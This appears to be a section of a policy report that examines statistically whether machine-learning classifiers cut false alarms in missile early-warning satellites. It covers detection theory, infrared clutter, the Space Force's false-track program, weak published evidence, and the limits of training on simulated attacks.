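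In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule detects the most targets for a given false alarm rate. The rule divides the probability of getting a reading from a launch by the probability of getting the same reading from clutter, and reports a target whenever this likelihood ratio exceeds a constant.

The proof starts from the fact that each reading a rule accepts adds to both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. To detect as much as possible within a fixed false alarm limit, engineers should first accept the readings that add the most detections per false alarm, then the next best, until they reach the limit. The likelihood ratio ranks the readings in this order. A rule that reaches the same limit with different readings has replaced some of these with others that add fewer detections for the same increase in false alarms.

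With one measurement, this result favours the simple threshold. In the example, the likelihood ratio for a score x is e to the power of 4x − 8, which always rises with x, so no classifier could improve on comparing the score with a threshold. At the threshold of 1.67, the ratio is about 0.27. To catch 99 percent of launches, the detector therefore has to report some scores that are nearly four times as likely under clutter as under a launch.

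Suppose the detector also has a second measurement of equal quality, with errors independent of the first. The two likelihood ratios then multiply, so the best rule adds the two scores and compares the sum with a single threshold, here about 4.7. The detector still catches 99 percent of launches, but it reports only about 43 of every 100,000 clutter events instead of 4,700.

Engineers could also give each measurement its own threshold and require an event to pass both. Catching 99 percent of launches this way would require setting each threshold at about 1.43, which gives a false alarm rate of 0.6 percent, about fourteen times higher than with the sum. These thresholds would reject a launch that scores 1.3 and 5, although the second score is overwhelming evidence, and accept a clutter event that scores 1.5 on both, although neither score is high. Separate thresholds make these errors because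 they ignore how far each score lies from its threshold, which the sum takes into account.

The figure of 0.04 percent assumes that errors in the two measurements are independent and that clutter follows a bell curve, which makes extreme scores very rare. If the measurements tend to go wrong together, much of the gain disappears. If one clutter event in a thousand is a glint that scores like a launch on both measurements, the false alarm rate more than triples, to about 0.14 percent, and most of the remaining false detections are glints. A third measurement would then help only if it separated glints from launches.

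Jeffrey and colleagues considered such outliers critical and regretted how few measurements of them existed. They wrote that design choices for infrared warning sensors were largely "based on conjecture" for lack of background data. The Neyman-Pearson rule requires the probability of each reading under clutter and under a launch, and nobody had good figures for the probabilities under clutter.

### What crosses the threshold by mistake

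According to Jeffrey and colleagues, the most important source of clutter at 2.7 micrometres is sunlight reflected from clouds higher than about six kilometres, which are common. Forden identified a bright spot in one satellite picture as almost certainly a thunderhead, a type of cloud that can reach 23 kilometres, above most of the water vapour that would otherwise absorb the light. A mirror-like glint, as in the Soviet alarm of 1983, can overwhelm any target's signal.

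Many other hot objects also show up. American scientists have used DSP data to look for volcanic eruptions and forest fires, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Defense Support Program DSP Satellites*. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the satellites also detected bombers flying on afterburner. Operators called the bombers "Slow Walkers" because they moved across the sensors more slowly than missiles, according to The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight. Even a civil weather satellite has registered the heat of a rocket's first stage in several infrared bands, as CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin, showed.

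| Source of the signal | Why it crosses a threshold | What tells it apart from a missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud edges and weather | A sharp edge survives the filter that removes the slowly varying background, and tall clouds reflect sunlight from above the absorbing air | Motion: a cloud drifts slowly, while a missile usually leaves its square within ten seconds |
| Sunlight glints | A mirror-like reflection can be brighter than a plume | Spectrum: sunlight is also strong at wavelengths where exhaust gases emit little. A satellite at another angle does not receive the glint |
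| Fires, gas flares and volcanoes | Hot gas emits in the same bands as rocket exhaust | Motion, altitude and duration: a fire stays in one place near the ground and may burn for hours, while a missile's engines stop within minutes |
| Aircraft on afterburner | Burning jet fuel produces hot water vapour and carbon dioxide | Speed and altitude: an aircraft is much slower and levels off instead of climbing out of the atmosphere |
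| Space launches | The engines are the same kind, and sometimes the booster is the same | Trajectory: the rocket heads for orbit, though this may not be clear in the first minutes |
| Missile test flights | The missile may be identical to one used in an attack | Trajectory: the predicted impact point lies in a test area |

None of these measurements is enough alone. According to Arms Control Wonk, some weather might defeat the motion check. If a storm front moved at an angle across the visible edge of the Earth, the Sun might light one thunderhead after another, and the bright spot would seem to travel like a missile. Forden thinks frequent images make such a false match harder, because natural events have to match more points on a plausible path, but he trusts a second satellite more. In a scenario from RAND, an American policy research organisation, a single Russian satellite detects flares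 near the missile fields in the northern United States, and nobody can tell at once whether they are launches, fires at oil or gas facilities, or sunlight on high clouds.

In the last two rows of the table, unlike the others, a rocket really did take off. Forden had no plume data for the Delta II, which launches satellites, so he modeled its plume with data from the Titan II, an old intercontinental missile. The United States later launched satellites on the Titan II itself, and Russia's Dnepr space launcher was a converted intercontinental missile. A booster gives off the same light in its first minutes whether it carries a satellite or a warhead. The likelihood ratio between the two is then close to 1, and by the Neyman-Pearson result no rule, whether fixed or learned, can separate them from those readings. The trajectory helps later on, but the sensors don't measure a commander's intent.

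### What a classifier learns

Engineers use machine learning when they have many measurements and cannot write down how probable each combination is. Each detection in a track has a time, a position and a brightness in one or more bands. Software can use these to calculate dozens of quantities, such as the object's speed, its rate of climb, how quickly it brightened, the ratio of its brightness in two bands, and its angle to the Sun. During training, the program uses its current settings to score a track labelled as a missile or as clutter, then adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error between the score and the label. It repeats this many thousands of times.

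With a standard measure of error, enough data and a flexible enough program, the score approaches the probability that a track with those measurements is a launch. This probability increases with the likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the score acts like the Neyman-Pearson rule without anyone having to work out the two distributions. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel note that in simple settings the optimal classifier is known to converge to the likelihood test. This is the strongest theoretical argument for the second premise, but it also implies that even a perfect classifier can only match the best rule for the measurements it receives.

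Many weak measurements can together work as well as a few strong ones. Suppose launches score only one standard deviation higher than clutter, on average, on each of 32 measurements. One measurement alone is almost useless, because a threshold that caught 99 percent of launches would let through 91 percent of the clutter. If the measurements' errors were independent, adding all 32 would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.04 percent, the same as for the two strong measurements together in the earlier example. But no operator could weigh 32 measurements in the few minutes available.

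Real measurements are harder to combine than this because some matter only in combination. At 60 kilometres, for example, a sudden dimming suggests an engine shutting down, but near the ground it means nothing. With thirty measurements, engineers would have to judge which of the 435 pairs interact. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), a study on finding plumes in satellite images, compares several ways of dealing with this. The baseline is a hand-set threshold on a few wavelength bands, including a near-infrared one because clouds and plumes look very similar in visible light. Naive Bayes, a simple learned classifier, assumes the bands are independent, but others, such as decision trees, do not. All of these methods classify one pixel at a time, while the study's neural networks also use the shape of the plume.

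Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, has been developing a program of this kind, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, for the Space Force. According to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, the company trains it on real-world data, and it uses characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude to flag tracks that do not look like missiles. An operator makes the decision. A Northrop director told the outlet that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which is the company's main argument for the software. Chinese researchers are doing similar work. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes studies that use machine learning to combine many measurable features of a missile.

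### The comparison with hand-built rules

Critics can object that this compares learned classifiers with a kind of system that no longer exists, one that only applies a fixed threshold. Even the early DSP design did more than that. It used selected wavelengths, filtered the background, and compared each bright square that passed the threshold with the same place ten seconds before and after. This comparison removed most natural false signals because they had hardly moved. According to Hruby and Miller, American warning radars also have to distinguish types of vehicle and calculate launch and impact points.

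These systems already count as artificial intelligence in the broad sense. According to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, early warning relies on rule-based AI, in which developers write the rules, to identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators. CNA, an American defence research organisation, found in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) that the United States had definitely implemented "classic AI" to combine sensor data for warning of an attack, but it was unclear whether the country had gone further. CNA thought Russia was very likely seeking to upgrade its warning radars with AI, and that there was a roughly even chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning. The study's survey of these programmes dates from 2022.

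The premise therefore has to be that a learned classifier beats the best hand-built rules that use the same measurements, which is much harder to show. In the worked example, the hundredfold fall in the false alarm rate came from the second measurement, and adding two numbers does not require machine learning. Engineers have built rules of this sort for decades. The patent *Infrared sniper detection enhancement* describes a muzzle flash detector that reports a shot only if the infrared signal is much larger than the visible one, which excludes sources that are bright in both. Johnson, McCalmont and colleagues, working on missile warning for aircraft, called comparing several bands one of the most promising techniques, particularly in heavy clutter (*Clutter and signatures from near infrared testbed sensor*, 2008). Richter and Tom mention a Chinese proposal to search several successive scans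 for a signal inside the area where a real target should appear next.

A study that gives its classifier five measurements and the fixed threshold only one provides little evidence about the value of learning. Supporters of learned classifiers need to give both methods the same data and let competent engineers tune the hand-built rules.

Advocates of learned classifiers can reply that hand-built rules have weaknesses that tuning does not remove. SIPRI notes that such rules perform poorly in novel situations and need constant, extensive updates. Many hand-built systems also apply a series of tests, each with its own threshold, and the worked example shows how this can worsen results. An engineer could replace the tests with a weighted sum, but would then need to find the right weights, which the simplest learned classifiers do from examples. Learning therefore probably helps even when both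 approaches use the same data, especially with many interacting measurements. With a few well-understood measurements, it may add almost nothing.

Learned detectors also lack the constant false alarm rate that the older radar method provides. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel write that these detectors are usually accurate, but that many applications require a constant rate. A program trained mostly on quiet backgrounds might raise far more false alarms on a stormy day, and nobody could say beforehand how many more. In *CFARnet*, Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this by training neural networks under a constraint that keeps the rate steady. They proved that, as data accumulate, the ideal detector under this constraint becomes equivalent to a classical test that estimates the unknown background and then compares likelihoods. In their experiments, designers could choose how much accuracy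 to give up for a steadier rate.

The two approaches can work together. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system that searches for gas plumes in data from an instrument on the International Space Station. The traditional filter, which looks for the known spectral signature of the gas, produced too many false alarms when used alone. In the new system, a learned model proposes candidates, and a physical model of how the gas absorbs light scores them. The paper reports that combining physics and machine learning far outperformed machine learning alone in detecting methane. Gas leaks are a much easier subject than missiles, since a leak missed on one orbit can be caught on the next, but a similar combination could work for missile warning. A warning system could keep its absorption bands and its motion check and apply a classifier only to the tracks that pass both.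 Judging by its name, Northrop's program seems to fit this design, working on tracks that other software has already formed.

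## Evidence that learned classifiers cut false alarms

Northrop Grumman's program for filtering out false tracks seems to be the only learned classifier with a published test result that was built for a working missile warning system. The public account of that test is a few sentences that the Space Force published in a notice of contest winners and later repeated almost word for word.

### The Space Force's numbers

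In 2022 the command that buys the Space Force's satellites and software held a contest for ideas that could strengthen the service quickly. Staff submitted more than 80 ideas, and False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning won first place (Kane, *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*). Anita McCorvey, whose office maintained the warning satellites, proposed it with her team. The project won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*).

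Both articles report that Space Force crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and that there are about 1,200 "false alarms", which at this stage means false tracks, for every real event. They also report a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 false and real tracks, in which the developers found that the program could remove 80 percent of the false tracks without discarding any real event.

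Neither Kane nor Sodders names the people who ran the study. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, credits the algorithms to Northrop and ties the 80 percent figure to the geosynchronous satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). That figure therefore comes from either the office that proposed the project or the company that built it. Nobody seems to have published the study, an independent check of it, or a comparison with better hand-written rules that use the same dozens of features.

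If one event in 1,201 is real, 6,500 events a month include five or six real ones, and crews see a false track about every seven minutes. An 80 percent cut in false tracks would leave about 1,300 a month, or one roughly every 34 minutes. Crews would have far less to review, but they would still see about 240 false tracks for each real event.

The monthly total of 6,500 events and the ratio of false tracks to real events may not be comparable. Together they imply five or six real events a month, or about 65 a year. In 2016 an Air Force colonel said that the satellites detected over 300 missile events and over 10,000 "events of interest" in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about 33 events of interest per missile, although some may have been fires or aircraft that the crews wanted to see. The six to 20 missiles of an uneventful shift at Buckley also add up to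 far more than 65 a year. Either the Space Force counts only some launches as real events, or the ratio describes an earlier stage of processing than the monthly total does. If all 6,500 events were real, for example, the ratio would imply 7.8 million false tracks a month, or three every second, and software would have to discard nearly all of them before any person saw them. Outsiders can't tell how much work an 80 percent cut would save without knowing which explanation is right.

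The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the program rejects. Sodders writes that the program would reduce the number of false events presented to operators. But John Stengel, the Northrop director in charge, told C4ISRNET that the software would still show operators tracks that did not look like real missiles and let them decide. If the software hides rejected tracks, operators won't see a missile that it wrongly rejects. If it only labels them, operators can catch the error, but they still have to look at every track and save time only by checking some less carefully. Kane compares the program to a spam filter, which suggests something in between, where operators could look at rejected tracks but seldom would.

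### What zero misses can show

The program's job is to remove false tracks, so its most important result is that it removed no real ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many real tracks the test contained, but the published accounts give only the total number of tracks. If the sample had the same mix as the crews' work, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, it contained about 83 real tracks.

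When a test finds no errors, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the program wrongly rejects a share p of real tracks, the chance that it rejects none of n independent real tracks is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is usually the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is close to 3/n when p is small. For 83 real tracks, it is 3/83, or about 3.6 percent.

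A program that rejected one real missile in 28 would still have had about a one in 20 chance of accepting all 83 real tracks in the test. At five or six real events a month, it would reject a real one about every five months. The true rejection rate may be far lower, but 83 real tracks are too few to show it.

The developers may have added extra real tracks to the sample, as people often do when one kind of example is rare. The limit depends heavily on how many they added.

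| Real tracks in a sample of 100,000 | Highest miss rate compatible with zero misses |
|---|---|
| 83 (the crews' mix) | 3.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent |
| 50,000 | 0.006 percent |

It is hard to see where the 50,000 real launches behind the reassuring last row would have come from. At 300 missile events a year, satellites would take more than 160 years to record that many. The developers could have reached that number by counting several tracks of the same launch or by adding simulated missiles. Tracks of one launch tend to pass or fail together, so a hundred of them are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate launches, and simulated missiles mainly test whether the program recognises the simulation.

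The result also depends on how the developers set the program's threshold. A natural method is to lower it until every real track in the sample passes, then count the false tracks that remain below it. If they did this, the test was guaranteed to show zero missed real tracks, and its only finding was the 80 percent reduction in false tracks. The next launch could still score lower than any in the sample. If the 83 real tracks and the next one all come from the same kind of launch, each of the 84 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one has a one in 84 chance, or 1.2 percent, of falling below the threshold. At 65 real events a year, the program would miss nearly one a year on average. This assumes that the developers trained the program on other tracks. If they trained and tested it on the same ones, the risk is higher.

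Someone also had to label each of the 100,000 tracks as real or false. Sodders says operational data logs informed the algorithms. If the labels came from those logs too, any real missile that a crew had dismissed would be labeled false, and removing it would count as a success for the program. Such mistakes are probably rare, because other intelligence often confirms a launch afterwards. But missiles that the satellites never tracked would not be in the logs.

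This limits how well the test can support the third premise, that a system with learned classifiers misses no more real attacks than the old one did. A filter on finished tracks cannot recover what earlier stages discarded, so the combined system misses every attack the old one missed, plus any the filter wrongly rejects. It could miss fewer attacks only if engineers also made the earlier stages more sensitive, and no one has reported that the proof of concept tested that.

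A better test would need about 3,000 real launches without a miss to show that the program rejects fewer than one real missile in a thousand. That would take ten years at 300 launches a year and 46 years at 65. Most of those launches would be test flights and short-range missiles in regional wars, so the results would be weaker evidence of how the program would handle a large attack on North America. The difference matters because STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes describes it, set a looser standard for regional warning than for an attack on North America. The 80 percent figure alone doesn't show which standard the developers were trying to meet.

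### Whether the tool is in use

Sodders expected operational acceptance, when crews formally take over a new system, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim also reported that Northrop's software would go into the SBIRS ground stations and start operational use in 2025. The Space Force does not seem to have announced that it accepted the software or that it dropped the project. It did announce the acceptance of new SBIRS equipment on 25 April 2025, but Space Systems Command, which had held the contest, describes this as a set of mobile ground stations that replace systems from the 1960s. The status of the false-track program is unknown, and it may be running without any announcement, since the Space Force keeps much of its warning software secret.

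On 23 September 2025, crews at Buckley accepted a much larger change, new ground software called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which turns raw data from the warning satellites into tracks. The 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted its hardware in April 2024. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent command, expects the new software to be more accurate and faster, and an officer quoted by Space Systems Command also cites longer tracking and faster detection. Neither command gives figures for these improvements or mentions the false-track program.

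SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the software, makes a stronger claim. It says that it uses machine learning at every level of the processing, and that this dramatically increases the system's sensitivity, so that it detects more and stealthier threats and follows them longer. SciTec does not mention fewer false alarms, and greater sensitivity usually brings more of them unless the software also gets better at telling signals apart. In a sponsored Breaking Defense interview, *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*, SciTec's David Simenc said that the new satellites produce more detections, tracks and false alarms than the old ones. FORGE may therefore have raised or lowered the number of false tracks that crews see.

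Simenc also said that the government chose SciTec through an open competition based on "hard data and blind testing", meaning that the competitors could not tune their programs to the test cases. The year-long competition ended in August 2022. The Space Force therefore probably has a direct comparison of several programs on the same data, but it has not published the results.

Simenc expected FORGE to enter use for regional warning in 2024 and for strategic warning in 2026. The first date slipped if he meant the acceptance that took place in September 2025. In October 2026, Firefly Aerospace said that FORGE had begun to take in data from an experimental wide-view satellite in geostationary orbit, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. It is not clear from public statements whether the software yet handles warning of an attack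 on North America.

The Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). McCorvey's office looked after these and the SBIRS satellites, so some of the 100,000 tracks may have come from sensors that no longer operate. The ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real event is also several years old, and the Space Force has since replaced some of the satellites and software that produced it.

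The Pentagon was still looking for better tools in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, wrote in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, track emerging threats and keep models of those threats current. It asked companies for AI software that combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports and displays the result within five seconds of receiving the data. The software must attach a confidence score to its outputs, show its reasoning and record where the data came from. Companies must also document their training and test data so the government can evaluate them.

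These requirements would answer several of the questions that the false-track study leaves open. However, DIU does not require evidence that a product beats existing systems, though it counts such evidence in a company's favour. The request also covers far more than early warning. Military Times linked it to the wars in which air defence crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The request does not name the tools that struggle and sets no limit on false alarms or missed missiles, so it is not evidence that Northrop's program failed. Reducing the load on operators also remains an official aim. A Space Force budget line pays for automation and machine learning to manage that load, according to a summary by HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

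### A journal article that assumed its data

Rahman (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Journal of Defence Studies). He compares missile defence systems with and without AI and concludes that the AI systems detect missiles faster, intercept more of them and have a much lower false positive (false alarm) rate. He supports this with t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference between two groups of measurements at least as large as the one observed.

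Rahman assumed error rates for each system, simulated missile attacks, and applied a t-test to the simulated numbers. He had no measurements from sensors or from any missile defence system, so the test can only reflect his assumptions. The statistic t equals the difference between the two averages divided by s√(2/n), where s is the spread within each group and n is the number of values in each. Quadrupling n therefore doubles t, and an author who assumes any difference can make it look as certain as he likes by simulating more values. Rahman reports a probability of about 9 × 10^−109 that chance alone would produce a gap in false positives at least this large. His figures match a test on 100 simulated values for each system.

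His assumptions also contradict his conclusion. He assumed a false positive rate of 0.5 for the AI system and 0.15 for the traditional one, explaining that AI would be more sensitive and so would mistake more harmless events for threats. Yet his t-test supposedly showed that the AI system had far fewer false positives. His summary table also swaps the two kinds of error, listing 0.5 and 0.15 as false negative rates (missed threats) and his false negative rates of 0.2 and 0.10 as false positive rates. The AI system is worse on both measures whichever labels are right. Perhaps 0.5 is a misprint for 0.05, which would agree with the direction of the test result but not with his explanation.

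The other results have the same weakness. Rahman reports that the AI system detects missiles faster but does not give the detection times he assumed. In a separate simulation of 100 missiles, he gave the AI system an 80 percent chance of stopping each one and the traditional system a 50 percent chance, then reported that the AI system stopped more. The article provides no evidence for or against the second premise, that learned classifiers beat fixed thresholds at telling harmless signals from missiles.

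### Tests on other sensors

Researchers in other fields have published much more about their tests than the Space Force has. The network that monitors for nuclear explosions under the test ban treaty faces a similar problem. Its stations record waves passing through the ground, and software joins the arrivals at different stations into events, much as warning software joins bright points into tracks. If the software joins unrelated arrivals, it reports an event that never happened. Analysts then correct the list of events.

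Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*, replaced the joining step with a probability model of where seismic events occur, how their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. They estimated many of the model's settings from past records. The new program missed about 60 percent fewer of the events on the analysts' corrected list than the software then in use, and it found some events that the analysts had missed.

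This comparison is stronger than most because the baseline was the software in service. But the main gain is fewer missed events, which does not show how many false events the program would remove at the same detection rate. The program is also a physics model with settings learned from data, so much of the gain may come from the physics. The events that the analysts missed are relevant to the Space Force's claim of zero discarded missiles because they show that even careful experts with far more time than a missile warning crew produced an incomplete list. A test that treats such a list as the truth will sometimes mark a correct answer as an error.

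Tests on infrared images compare learned programs with thresholds more directly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested a neural network on images in which each target covers only a few pixels. Older methods for such images suppress the smooth background and apply a threshold, roughly as the DSP satellites did. On the same images, the network found more of the targets than these methods and marked fewer background pixels by mistake. Because it did better on both measures, the result does not depend on the choice of thresholds.

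But each image was a single frame, so none of the methods could use motion, which is the best way to rule out clouds and fires. The researchers also made one of their data sets by placing artificial targets on real backgrounds. The older methods they tested were general-purpose filters, a much weaker baseline than a warning system that engineers have tuned for decades.

They also counted false alarms by the pixel, and even a low rate per pixel can produce many false alarms across a satellite's whole view. At about a kilometre per pixel, a DSP satellite's view of the Earth contained roughly 90 million pixels. One false pixel in a million would mean about 90 false detections in every ten-second sweep, or nearly 800,000 a day. Software would still have to discard almost all of these by checking whether they moved like a missile. A gain on single images may therefore shrink or disappear once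 the system links detections into tracks.

There is even less public evidence for missile defence radars. Inknowvation, a database of small business research contracts, describes prototype learning programs that a company called TSC built to reduce the effect of harmless objects on these radars. TSC showed that the approach was feasible on a "surrogate problem", a stand-in for the real one, and planned to test it on measured data next. The description, which officials cleared for release in December 2020, gives no error rates.

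A hand-written rule can filter out many of the false alarms caused by sunlight glints. *An Enhanced Contextual Fire Detection Algorithm for MODIS* (Giglio, Descloitres and colleagues, 2003) describes one in software that finds fires in images from two NASA satellites. The software rejects a possible fire if the spot is bright in reflected sunlight and the satellite's line of sight is close to the direction in which a smooth surface would reflect the Sun. A similar calculation could probably have flagged the alignment that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983, since engineers can work out the positions of the Sun and the satellite in advance. But such a rule can also reject a real fire inside the glint, and a warning centre that ignored a missile field during a glint would miss any launch from it in that time.

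## Training without examples of a real attack

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so no archive contains the signals of one. The third premise, that learned classifiers cut false alarms without missing a real attack, therefore cannot be tested directly. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a US Navy officer's thesis, illustrates learning from labelled examples with software that detects cancer in medical images. Hospitals have many confirmed cancers to use as examples, whereas a missile warning centre has only records of many harmless events and many launches that were not part of a nuclear attack.

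### Launches that stand in for an attack

Developers have four substitutes for examples of a real attack: missile tests, space launches, missiles fired in regional wars, and simulation. Each differs from a large nuclear attack in several ways.

| Source of examples | How many at once | Trajectory | Timing | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | Usually one, sometimes a few | From a known site to a known impact area | Often announced beforehand | Little or none |
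| Space launches | One | From a known pad towards orbit | Usually on a published schedule | None |
| Battlefield missiles | Sometimes more than a hundred | Short flights with shorter engine burns | During a war, when crews expect them | Fires, explosions and interceptor launches |
| Simulation | Any number | Any that the designers model | Any | Only what the designers think of |
| Large nuclear attack | Probably hundreds within minutes | Long flights from several directions | Possibly a surprise | Possibly jamming, cyberattacks, strikes on sensors and nuclear explosions in space |

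Missile tests are the closest match to a real attack in hardware, since both may use the same type of missile. But North Korea fires its long-range missiles almost straight up so that they land in nearby seas, while an attack on the United States would take a much flatter path. The only missiles that countries are recorded as having fired at an enemy in large numbers are battlefield missiles, such as the more than 180 ballistic missiles Iran launched at Israel on 1 October 2024. Battlefield missiles have less powerful engines than intercontinental missiles, and their targets were far from North America.

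Every past warning of hundreds of intercontinental missiles has been false, including those caused by a simulated attack in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. A program trained on the warning centres' logs, with the number of simultaneous launches as an input, could therefore learn to treat a mass launch as a fault. Developers can leave out that input or add simulated mass attacks to the training data. If they add simulated attacks, the program learns what a mass attack looks like from the simulation.

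Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that useful simulated data require accurate knowledge of an adversary's missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, the training data will be wrong too, and there may be too few real launches to reveal the mistake. Kallenborn writes in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019) that states with better intelligence networks will have better training data. He was discussing software that searches for mobile missile launchers, but the point also applies to launches. He adds that secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge whether the data are good enough. To guard against bad data, Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, though this would help less if one simulator had produced all the data.

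### A new missile meets an old classifier

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. It can affect the mix of events or their appearance.

The mix of real and false tracks would change abruptly in an attack. For example, a track's measurements might be 300 times as likely to come from a launch as from clutter. If there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the odds that this one is real are 300 to 1,200, and a well-trained program will estimate a 20 percent chance that it is. If real tracks were as common as false ones, the same track would have a 99.7 percent chance of being real. Engineers can correct the program by changing a single number, but first someone has to decide that an attack has become likely, and the warning system is supposed to provide the evidence for that decision.

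A change in a missile's appearance is harder to correct for. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a system that was trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles and misclassifies a new North Korean one. The result could be a false alarm or a missed attack.

In the earlier worked example, where clutter scores average 0 and launches average 4, a threshold of 1.67 catches 99 percent of launches. Suppose those launches were of familiar missiles, and a new missile has a dimmer plume, so its tracks average only 2. The same threshold catches 63 percent of them, and the program classifies the rest as clutter. The false alarm rate is still 4.7 percent because the clutter hasn't changed. Someone who checked only the monthly number of false tracks would see nothing unusual.

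The program could also raise a wrong alarm. Many classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. They calculate a score for each label, then turn the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the labels are "Russian submarine missile", "Chinese missile" and "harmless", and a track scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the new missile fits all three labels badly, each score might be ten points lower, but the probabilities would be the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. A North Korean test could then appear on a crew's screen as a probable Russian attack.

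The launch point would often expose this second mistake, since satellites can distinguish a launch in North Korea from one on the Russian coast. The launch point is less informative when a submarine fires the missile. New missiles will also share some features with known ones, because any long-range missile has to burn a great deal of fuel, climb out of the atmosphere and reach several kilometres a second. A classifier that relies mainly on motion should therefore handle new missiles better than one that relies on brightness or colour. Separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs might catch some of the remaining cases, though an adversary might deliberately create others.

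### How well simulated training carries over

Nobody seems to have published results from testing missile warning software on real launches after training it on simulated ones. Researchers have run similar tests with vehicles and drones, and have usually found a loss of accuracy. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) classes this loss as a form of distribution shift, and lists differences in the objects' appearance, the environment, the sensor, the background and the arrangement of the scene among the causes.

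The radar evidence comes from programs that identify vehicle types in aerial radar images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained such programs entirely on simulated images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real ones. They used ready-made 3D models from the internet and did not adjust them to match the real vehicles. This makes the test more realistic, since engineers who simulate a foreign missile also have to work from an imperfect model. Programs trained with one simulator identified 80.6 percent of the real images correctly, those trained with another identified 86.4 percent, and those trained with both identified 87.9 percent. Since the vehicle models and the learning method were the same, the gap of almost six points between the two simulators came from how they calculated the radar echoes.

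These figures probably understate how well the programs could tell a vehicle from clutter. The combined version labelled 20 percent of the images of one Soviet tank, the T-72, as the similar T-62. Counting the two tanks as one type raises its accuracy to 92 percent. The team also reports similar results on a second set of real images, which showed different vehicles, came from a different radar and were not used in training.

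In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated ground under the vehicles. Accuracy on real images was 78 percent when they left out the echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, 79 percent with perfectly flat ground, and between 82 and 86 percent with rough ground. When they trained on nine kinds of rough ground at once, they reached 87 percent without having to guess which kind was right. They also describe an earlier method that scored almost 95 percent on a data set whose makers had matched the simulated vehicles closely to the real ones, but 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

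Varying the simulation protects a program only against uncertainties its designers know about. They could vary the brightness, burn time, number of missiles and viewing angle in a simulated attack, but not something that has not occurred to them, as the glints of 1983 had not occurred to Oko's designers.

The infrared results are similar. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 artificial thermal images of drones. Programs trained only on artificial images did poorly on real ones, but further training on 100 real images of drones improved them substantially. The researchers caution that their images did not model the physics of heat accurately, so a better simulator might have produced better results.

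Satellites record hundreds of real missile launches a year, which is fairly encouraging because developers could train a warning program on simulated attacks and then correct it with the real launches. However, the correction would fit the program more closely to tests and regional wars, and might weaken what it had learned from the simulated attacks.

Real data from the setting where a program will be used are much more useful for training than substitutes. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports on programs that find vehicles in infrared drone images of places absent from their training data. They are scored out of 100, with credit for finding vehicles and penalties for false detections. Adding ordinary photographs of the new places, converted to greyscale, to the training data raised the score by 8.5 points on one data set and 8.1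 on another. Adding real infrared images of those places raised it by 16.7 and 26.7 points. Artificial infrared images made from the photographs recovered only part of the performance lost in the new places. Missile warning has no equivalent of the real infrared images, because they would have to come from an actual attack.

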